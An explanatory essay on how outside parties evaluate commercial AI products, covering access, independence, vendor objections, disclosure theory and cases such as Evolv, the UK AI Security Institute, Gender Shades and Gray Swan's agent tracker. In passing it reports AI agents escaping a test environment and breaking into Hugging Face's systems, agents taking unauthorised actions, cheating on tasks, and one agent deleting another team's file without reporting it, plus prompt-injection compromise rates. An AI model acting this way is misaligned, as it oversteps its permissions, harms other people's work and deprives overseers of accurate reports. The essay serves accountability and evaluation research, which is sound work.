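# Access and Independence in Third-Party Evaluation of Commercial AI Products

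## What independent evaluation of an AI product involves

An evaluation of an AI product measures what the product does, for example how often a scan-reading program misses a tumour, whether a tutoring app improves pupils' algebra, or how many faults a coding assistant writes into a program. The vendor, the company that develops or sells the product, runs such tests before release and usually afterwards. A customer, such as a hospital or school district, may run its own tests before signing a contract. A third-party evaluation is a study by people who neither make the product nor buy it for their own use, such as university researchers, journalists, nonprofit laboratories, government institutes and audit firms.

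Writers define "third party" differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) include anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company, with the same shareholders and chief executive. If the concern is a conflict of interest, the evaluator has to come from outside the company.

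A vendor's testers have full access to its product but also a reason to judge it favorably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that company statements may draw on insider access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts but see too little to judge the risks. Customers are somewhere in between, since they have the real patients or pupils but often know little about how the product works. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about the agency's own system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply a credible, complete and timely set, which impaired later audits.

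### The model, the product and the service

A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a diagnosis or a question into a paragraph. A product is a model plus everything the vendor adds to it, including the standing instructions that go with each request (the prompt), filters that block some inputs or outputs, the interface, and updates to all of these. In a service, the customer submits a job, and the vendor runs the product and returns the result. In a hybrid service, the vendor's human workers produce part of the output.

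Testing a model on its own does not show how well a product built on it performs. Suppose a company sells schools a homework helper that runs on another firm's general-purpose model. A researcher types 500 algebra problems directly into the model, and it solves 480, or 96%. But pupils photograph their worksheets, and the app shrinks the photographs until small exponents are unreadable, so 70 of those 480 problems now get wrong answers. A filter meant to block talk of drugs and weapons rejects another 30 because they mention doses of medicine or the flight of an arrow. The pupils get 380 right answers, or 76%. The product could also do better than the model, since a calculator inside the app might correct most of the 20 answers the model got wrong. If the company later switches to a cheaper model, both percentages are out of date.

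Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part of it. They also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie every finding to a stated version, purpose, setting and group of users, and would not assume it holds for another workplace or population. In their example, the same model can screen job applicants or draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation.

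Tests of the bare model are still useful because they are cheaper to run and easier to compare, and because a weakness in a model can affect every product that uses it. A school choosing software also needs to know how the product itself behaves.

### What an evaluator needs

At a minimum, an evaluator needs the product on terms that permit testing. Anyone with a credit card can get a consumer app, but the vendor of a hospital system or a network security sensor may sell only to customers it has approved.

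The evaluator also needs a version of the product that doesn't change during the study. Vendors can update online products without notice, so a three-month study may average results over several versions, and nobody can repeat it afterwards. Usually only the vendor can freeze a version or confirm which one was running on a given day.

Usage data are harder to get. They include logs of what people asked, complaints, incidents, and cases where a person overrode the system. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the organisations that deploy a product hold whatever usage data exist, but often nobody collects any. The developer holds separate records of how it trained the model, which versions and settings it used, and what errors it found before release. A thorough evaluation of a product in use needs both sets of records, so the evaluator may need two organisations to cooperate.

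*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of sources for an evaluator working inside a company: infrastructure, documents and staff. Infrastructure means the live systems, including unreleased models. Documents include test results, activity logs and incident reports. Staff can explain both, and an outsider who cannot talk to them may never learn which document to ask for.

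An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An evaluator with white-box access can inspect or modify the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside tests of the most advanced models have gone through an external interface, and deeper access can expose faults that ordinary outputs do not show.

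Both terms concern only the model, and an evaluator can work inside a company without even black-box access to the relevant model. In July and August 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They were investigating how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worked as embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the vendor with access to internal systems. Yet Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

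### Five questions about independence

Vendor involvement is any part the vendor plays in a study: money, data, staff, choice of version, design, review or authorship. With so many ways to be involved, "independent" makes a poor yes-or-no label. It is better to ask five separate things:

- Who pays?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who sets the method?
- Who controls the data?
- Who decides on publication?

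An evaluator may receive money or support in kind from the company it assesses, and support in kind is easier to overlook. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, arranged to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR discloses that it has received access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model, from companies whose models it has assessed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats credits from a provider differently from a charity's grant, based on whether the giver can take the resource back at will during the funded period. This test seems sensible for cash too.

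The choice of evaluator matters even when the fee is fair. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong if it covers all outside testing, because most third-party assessments, according to Brundage and colleagues, use public information and public products, which evaluators can study without being chosen by a company. The complaint is much stronger for studies that depend on private access.

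The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes three jobs that an outside assessor may do: confirm a developer's claims, apply its own methods, or supplement the developer's expertise. Readers of a press release can easily miss the difference. An assessor can honestly rerun a developer's test and get the same score without checking whether the test measures anything users care about.

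Whoever controls the test data can limit what any evaluation method finds. A vendor that supplies the test scans can leave out blurred ones, either on purpose or because its archive never held any. External validation, which tests a product on data or sites not used in its development, guards against this. Control over the means of running tests raises the same problem. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes in which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan team helped shape the evaluation's content but, as far as is recorded, did not have the means to carry it out. Other institutes had those means in this case, but in other evaluations the vendor may have them.

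Editorial control over an evaluation is the power to decide what the report says and whether it is published. A redaction right is narrower and lets the vendor, by contract, have specified information removed before publication. People disagree about how much of either power a vendor should have. On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. A vendor may even be able to block a study it took no part in if its licence has a benchmark clause, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent.

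A study can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Two hypothetical studies of the same fraud-detection program illustrate this. In the first, a university team wins a public grant and designs its own test, but the vendor supplies the transactions and can veto the paper. In the second, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, but the laboratory writes its own protocol, collects transactions from three banks, and has a contract that lets it decide what to publish.

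| Question | University team | Commercial laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Public funder | Vendor |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Public funder | Vendor |
| Who sets the method? | University team | Laboratory |
| Who controls the data? | Vendor | Laboratory |
| Who decides on publication? | Vendor | Laboratory |

The laboratory's result is probably more reliable than the university's, because the vendor could neither choose the transactions nor withhold a bad score. A reader who checks only the funding statement will miss this and trust the university. However, a laboratory that hopes for another contract has its own reason to score leniently.

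### The tension between access and independence

The vendor controls most of what an evaluator needs beyond the product itself. Unless a law or a powerful customer compels the vendor to share it, the evaluator has to negotiate access, which gives the vendor influence over the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who give assessors non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

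Vendors have real reasons for wanting terms on evaluation. Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a fair answer to the secrecy problem, but the public learns only what the evaluator is free to disclose, and the vendor helps write the contract that sets those limits.

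When access is voluntary, the vendor also decides what it includes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement did not meet the pledge.

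More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for both deep access and independence. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and protection from retaliation. A contract can secure much of this. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, cannot deal with the hope of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody makes a threat. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a fictional evaluator who fears that a harsh report will lose him both a job offer and later evaluations. The example makes the incentive clear, but it is not evidence of how often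 real evaluators give in to it.

Adan and colleagues examined how dependence affected twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control its computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the definition, because they count an evaluator as independent only if it can also repeat its tests and continue its work over time. That requirement is still reasonable, because an evaluator whose access lapses after one report cannot check whether the vendor fixed the faults it reported.

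An evaluator who refuses all cooperation with the vendor may test an old version of the product or set it up incorrectly. The vendor can dismiss the result because only the vendor has the records that would show whether the test was valid.

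## Why companies refuse or restrict outside studies

Companies that turn away outside evaluators usually give a reason, and most of these reasons have some merit. But a reason that justifies one restriction may not justify another. For example, a vendor worried that someone will steal its model's weights can fairly require evaluators to work in a locked room, but that worry does not justify editing their conclusions.

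Two documents set out much of the industry's case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members work with outside assessors. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, followed three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. Neither document is a neutral guide to how much access companies should give. Even so, the Forum lists independence of judgment among the features of an effective assessment, so a vendor that demands a veto over conclusions is asking for more than its own industry body defends. Both documents deal with the most advanced models, and some of their arguments are weaker for a reading app or a scheduling tool.

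### Trade secrets and security

A rival who reads a detailed study might learn which hospitals supplied the training scans, how the vendor words its prompts, or what score triggers an alarm. Vendors also have a legal reason for caution, since American and European law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to give assessors the minimum information necessary and to protect training data and weights.

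The need to protect trade secrets justifies a confidentiality agreement, a right to redact a list of named items, and a secure room where the evaluator can read documents but not copy them. It does not justify withholding results. Learning that a program missed 11% of small tumours does not help a rival build a similar program. Occasionally the finding and the secret are hard to separate, for example when a fault comes from one unusual source of training data. The evaluator can then report the fault and its frequency but leave out the source.

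Vendors may also cap the number of inputs an outsider can send, because a rival could train a copy of the product on its answers. A low cap can make a study too imprecise to be useful. An evaluator needs about 9,500 cases to measure a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 1,000 cases, the margin grows to about 0.6 points, so the result would fit a true rate of either 0.5% or 1.5%. A vendor can deal with the copying risk by raising the cap for a named evaluator who promises not to train anything on the answers.

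Security concerns overlap with secrecy, but a security breach can harm the public as well as the vendor. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of giving evaluators access to a model: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. They rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from querying the model to working with its internals, training data or computing infrastructure. The ratings are expert judgments from the workshops rather than counts of actual incidents.

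All seven risks arise from what the evaluator can access. Hurel and colleagues draw on remedies that limit this access, such as granting only what the task needs and only for a limited time. A secure room, vetted staff and expiring passwords are all reasonable precautions.

Publication carries a separate risk, because a full account of how to get past a safeguard also serves as instructions. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair, commonly 90 days, and then publish. The same reasoning supports delaying publication of an AI evaluation and redacting the method, but not keeping the failure secret permanently. An evaluator can report getting past a filter in 40 of 100 attempts without printing the 40 prompts.

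The security argument is hardest to answer for physical equipment. Anyone who learns that a school's weapons scanner misses a certain kind of knife can exploit the flaw right away, and the school may not replace the scanner for years. But the school also needs to know about the flaw, because it relies on the scanner during that time. The least bad option is probably to tell customers about the specific weakness privately and immediately, and to publish only the overall detection rate.

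### Customers' privacy and staff time

A vendor's contracts with hospitals and schools, or privacy law, may forbid it to give evaluators usage data such as patients' scans and pupils' chats. Removing names doesn't always solve the problem, because a pupil can still be identified if she has typed in her street, her school and her brother's illness.

A vendor can therefore fairly refuse to hand over raw logs. It could let the evaluator read them in a secure room, if its customers agree. It could also run the evaluator's queries itself and return only totals, leaving out any group so small that a reader might recognise someone in it. The second arrangement makes the evaluation less independent, because the vendor performs part of the analysis. The evaluator can partly check the vendor's work by planting test records whose correct answers it knows.

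Privacy does not justify refusing a test on the evaluator's own inputs, such as essays the researchers wrote or scans from patients who agreed to take part. It also does not justify a vendor withholding aggregate figures, such as the share of the software's summaries that nurses had to correct.

A more modest objection, and often an honest one, is that outside studies take staff time. If six universities each asked an eight-person start-up for 40 hours of an engineer's help, the requests would take 240 hours, or six weeks of one engineer's work, for studies that may bring in no revenue. Large developers make a similar complaint, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power.

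A vendor short of time can reasonably set up a queue, charge for its costs, narrow the scope, or write one set of instructions for all researchers. Its engineers' workload doesn't justify stopping a researcher who has bought the product and wants no help. Lack of time is also a less convincing excuse if the vendor finds plenty of time for researchers who have praised its product before.

### Poor methods and old versions

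Some outside studies are poorly done. An evaluator may set the product up wrongly, test an old version, or choose cases that no customer would submit. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, that few people combine testing skill with deep knowledge of the subject, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It adds that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original test.

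These are good arguments for involving the vendor early. The Forum finds reviews of a test's method most valuable early, when the designers can still change the method, and that presumably holds for outsiders' tests too. A vendor could comment on the plan before anyone collects data, check the draft for factual errors, and publish a reply beside the study. If the evaluator has used an old version of the product by mistake, a short delay to repeat the test is fair.

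A veto is different, because the vendor would use it after seeing the result. Suppose a product's true accuracy is 90%, and five flawed studies report 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%, which average to the correct figure. If the vendor finds methodological faults in the two lowest and blocks them, the remaining three average 92%, even though the faults are real.

The complaint about methods also applies to vendors' own tests. According to the Forum, repeating a developer's tests often reveals errors in the original testing, or scores that shift with small changes in wording. If bad testing is the worry, having more outsiders repeat the tests should help. A vendor that updates its product every month can always complain that a study tested an old version. The best answer is to run the same test on the new version and publish both scores.

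### Lawsuits, investors and bad results

A damaging study can cost a company money even if customers keep buying the product. An injured customer's lawyer may use it to argue that the company knew about a defect, and shareholders may sue if it contradicts what executives told them. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise against allowing outside studies. At a publicly traded company, an evaluator may also learn something that would move the share price.

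The last point justifies a promise not to trade on the information, and perhaps a few days' delay so that all investors hear the news together. The fear of lawsuits justifies very little restriction. A study might provide evidence of a defect, but the defect harms people whether or not anyone has measured it, and they have a stronger claim to know about it than the vendor has to keep it secret.

Vendors rarely say that they fear a bad result, and the fear is hard to detect because they can cite any of the other reasons instead. It is understandable, since a poor score may lose a large contract while a good one only confirms what the sales staff already told the customer, but it justifies only a right of reply.

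An evaluator can test whether a vendor's stated reason for refusing a study is the real one by offering a narrow restriction that addresses it. For example, the evaluator can offer to use invented records if the vendor cites privacy, or to withhold the details for 90 days if it cites attackers. If the vendor still refuses, it probably has another reason.

### Why silence should look like bad news

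In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers with a theory of why hiding a bad result should not work. The theory applies to sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

Suppose products come in five equally likely quality levels, from 1 to 5, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 3. Sellers at levels 4 and 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they disclose. The remaining silent sellers are at levels 1 to 3, so buyers pay them 2. Level 3 sellers then disclose too, which lowers the price for silent sellers to 1.5, so level 2 sellers also disclose. Only level 1 sellers gain nothing by disclosing, so buyers can infer that any silent seller's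 product is level 1.

This result depends on disclosure being free. If disclosing costs 0.6, companies at levels 3, 4 and 5 still disclose, but a company at level 2 would keep only 1.4 (2 minus 0.6), less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent. At a cost of 1.2, companies at level 3 stay silent too.

| Cost of disclosing | Levels that stay silent | Price of a silent product | What the best silent product would keep after disclosing |
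|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.8 |

How much a vendor discloses depends partly on what buyers infer from silence. The table assumes that buyers begin without suspicion and learn step by step. When disclosure has a cost, more suspicious buyers can produce a different stable outcome. If they assume from the start that silence means level 1 and pay only 1, a vendor at level 2 discloses even at a cost of 0.6, because the 1.4 it keeps is more than the 1 it would get by staying silent.

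An outside study takes engineers' time, secure rooms and legal review, and it risks a leak. Vendors complain about these burdens, which can keep a product of average quality out of independent tests. If the procedure were less burdensome, fewer respectable vendors would refuse, and a refusal would then look worse.

### Why real markets reveal less

Many buyers don't notice that anything is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory game. Players who held information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was less so. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and a school district that buys one reading program every six years gets very little.

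Suppose disclosure is free again in the five-level example, but half the buyers ignore silence and pay 3 for any silent product. If levels 1 and 2 stay silent, attentive buyers pay 1.5, so a seller who meets both kinds of buyer equally often gets 2.25 on average. A level 2 seller now does better by staying silent than by disclosing and getting 2.

Noisy tests can deter even the makers of good products from allowing outside studies. Suppose a hospital requires a level 4 product and already uses one, but the available test scores such products one level too low a quarter of the time. The vendor already has the contract, so it gains nothing from a score of 4 or 5 and may lose the hospital if the product scores 3. It therefore refuses the test, even though the product is as good as the vendor claims.

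Sellers may also stay silent because they don't have the evidence that buyers suspect them of hiding, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. In the same example, suppose half the sellers have no test result, whatever their quality, and the rest can disclose theirs for free. Sellers with results at level 1 or 2 can now stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without results. The average quality of the silent group is about 2.57, so level 3 sellers disclose their results but level 2 sellers do not.

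A vendor must decide whether to let a university team study its product and publish the result before either side has seen that result. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, by contrast, the seller already has the proof and chooses whether to show it. If a vendor has no idea how its product will perform on the team's patients, its refusal contains no information about quality. But most vendors have run some tests of their own and can at least guess.

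### What a refusal tells an observer

A vendor's refusal is evidence of a weaker product, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often vendors with good products also refuse. In a hypothetical market of 200 vendors, 100 have good products and 100 have bad ones, and 90 of those with bad products refuse outside studies. If 60 of the vendors with good products also refuse, 90 of the 150 refusals come from vendors with bad products, so a refusal raises the probability that a product is bad only from 50% to 60%. If only 10 of the vendors with good products refuse, the probability rises to 90%.

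A refusal is more damaging when outside testing is cheap and routine in the industry, when the vendor turns down every evaluator and every compromise, and when it advertises a precise accuracy figure while doing so. If a vendor refuses one inexperienced team but accepts another team with a similar plan, the refusal is weak evidence about the product.

When a company refuses an outside study, it leaves a gap in the evidence about its product. A customer can reasonably treat the company's claims as unproven without deciding that they are false, and that may be enough reason to choose a competitor. The refusal doesn't prove that the product has a fault, or show what the fault is or how serious it is.

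### Evolv and IPVM

Evolv Technology, an American company, sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. Its software is supposed to tell weapons from everyday objects such as keys and phones, so that visitors can enter without emptying their pockets. IPVM, a subscription-funded publication that tests security equipment, wanted to test the scanner, but Evolv refused.

Evolv publicly objected to IPVM's work on the grounds that publishing a blueprint of a security system helps people who want to defeat it. This is a serious argument for withholding which knives get through and at what settings, but a much weaker one for withholding the overall detection rate, particularly when the company's marketing made claims about how well the scanner detected weapons. Delaying publication and giving Evolv the right to redact details would have met most of the concern. IPVM continued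 without Evolv's consent, using documents such as customers' public records, and reported evidence that Evolv had influenced a supposedly independent test report.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of deceiving customers about what its scanners could do. According to the complaint, one school's system failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing in October 2022. Staff later made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims about its scanners and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It said the inquiry had concerned its past marketing, not the effectiveness of its technology.

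The disclosure theory would predict this sequence, though one case can't confirm the theory and a settlement is not a court's finding. Schools and their pupils bore the consequences of the missing test. The schools had signed contracts lasting several years, and they learned about the trade-off between missed knives and false alarms by using the scanner on their pupils.

### The UK AI Security Institute

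The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models, where possible before release. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It depends on companies to submit models voluntarily.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch and said that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the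 company was working with the US government to widen access, but the quoted statement gave no reason for the restriction.

Others offered different explanations. The Next Web reports that UK officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, while an American lawyer blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. In August, AISI's testers had caught both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions. Fear of another bad result is not a very convincing explanation, though, because OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

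On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models, and that this was American policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, named the affected models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days before the Politico report.

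The White House's request had some precedent. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order from earlier in 2026 that provided for the US government to preview some models, on a voluntary basis, before any other trusted partner. Neither company explained its position in public. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether either would have withheld anything if the White House had not asked.

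The American security argument can justify a delay, which is what the White House asked for, but a delay past the launch date defeats the purpose of a pre-release test. AISI could still have found dangerous behavior in Mythos 5.1 after 1 September, but it could no longer have warned Anthropic before customers started using the model. The official's other argument, that the companies are American, explains who goes first but has no bearing on whether British testing is safe.

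On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would hold, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

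AISI still gets deeper access to OpenAI's models than the public does. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which measured how well the models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled.

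## Studying a product without the company's permission

An evaluator whom a vendor turns away can often buy the product and test it as a customer. The evaluator then works without the vendor's records or help, and may break the vendor's terms of service, the contract that users accept when they sign up. The vendor can respond by closing accounts or suing, although American courts have made some lawsuits harder to win since 2020.

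### Buying the product or querying it online

The simplest method is to buy the product and use it. A purchased reading app has the same filters and interface that pupils get, so the evaluator tests the product rather than the bare model. If the software runs on the evaluator's own computer, the evaluator can also keep it unchanged by blocking updates. But the evaluator doesn't learn how other customers use the product or how often they override it. Cost also limits this method, since a consumer app may cost $20 a month while a hospital system needs a long contract and an installation team.

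Many vendors also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send inputs and collect outputs automatically. At two cents an answer, 10,000 answers would cost $200. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out whole tasks on their own, cost much more to test. At $5 a run, 10,000 runs would cost $50,000.

An API may bypass the app's own instructions and filters. When filters do apply, evaluators with black-box access often can't tell why a request failed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the cause may be a separate filter on the input, the model itself, or the interface cutting off the reply.

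Silent updates are easier to detect than to prevent. A researcher can ask the same 200 control questions every day. If the score falls from 90% to 80% in the sixth week, the product has probably changed, and the researcher can analyse the earlier and later answers separately. A study comparing two products should test both on the same days, because an update to one could otherwise look like a difference in quality.

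Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. Evaluators can then test the model without an account that the developer could suspend, and the developer can't change their copy during the study. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much outside testing concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly for these reasons. Easy access can therefore draw researchers away from the products that most need testing.

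### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed how much an outsider can learn from a public interface. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and compared the programs' outputs with the labels.

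IBM's program misclassified about 12% of the faces. Its error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on the second figure is roughly six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The researchers could not establish the cause because they had no access to the photographs on which the companies had trained their programs.

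In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini sent the same portraits to newer versions of the three programs and to two products the first study had left out.

| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
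| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had improved, while the two newly tested companies, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that bad publicity led vendors to fix the problem. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison group had only two products and nobody knows how they would have scored in the first test. A vendor could also have tuned its program to official portraits without improving it as much on other images, such as security-camera footage.

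Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its service. Recording the date and any version number for every query makes this complaint easier to answer.

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a security start-up. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. In one of them, Gray Swan used 20 models and 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

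OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore easily separates Opus from Grok, but a difference of three or four points isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose one leading model over another.

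The results also vary by hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A low cheating rate does not show that a model is safe in other ways, and the 25 scenarios may not resemble a particular customer's work.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train models on them. This also means outsiders can't check whether each scenario was fair, so readers depend on Gray Swan's judgment.

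Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps editorial control over the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which appears to be a translation of a TechCrunch report. This makes the tests more independent than most studies done with a vendor's cooperation can be. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests, so it has a reason to be lenient. The prompt-injection results show no sign of leniency towards Nvidia. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last, and attackers had a 94.3% chance of compromising it over 15 different attacks.

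### Posing as users

Some products treat users differently according to their age, location or history. To study this, researchers create test accounts and pose as users such as a 13-year-old asking a chatbot about diets. If two accounts differ in only one detail, researchers can measure the effect of that detail.

Suppose a researcher submits 400 pairs of job applications to a hiring program, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 320 pairs the program treats both applications alike. In 60 pairs it rejects only the woman, and in 20 only the man. If the name made no difference, the 80 unequal pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would almost never happen. The researcher has good evidence that the program responds to the name, but doesn't know how many real women it has rejected, because real applicants differ in many other ways.

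Test accounts can also be unrealistic. A new account with no friends, no purchases and perfectly regular habits may get unusual treatment, and the vendor may recognise it as fake. Many vendors' terms forbid false identities, so detection can end the study. It is also an ethical problem if real people waste time answering invented applicants, which is a good reason to keep the number of tests small.

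### Data from users and customers

Real users can donate their own data by sending in screenshots or exported chat histories, or by installing a browser extension that records what a website shows them. New York University's Ad Observatory used such an extension to collect the political advertisements that volunteers saw on Facebook. Donated data can reveal personalised treatment that would not appear in a test account. But the volunteers are not a random sample, and a chat or social media page may contain information about people who never agreed to take part.

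Researchers can also gather complaints that users have already made public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, taken from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and sorted by an AI classifier. It rates 121 as severe and 1,468 as negligible, and describes them all as reports rather than verified events. Researchers can use the collection to find kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They can't use it to establish how often agents fail, because people rarely post about successful tasks and nobody knows how many there were.

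Researchers can study a product through a customer's records without asking the vendor. A hospital, for example, knows how many patients its software assessed, which alerts its nurses ignored and which patients later fell ill, and it may let university researchers analyse those records. Such records are often the best evidence of how a product performs in use. But the hospital may not have recorded which version was running, and its contract may forbid it to share the results.

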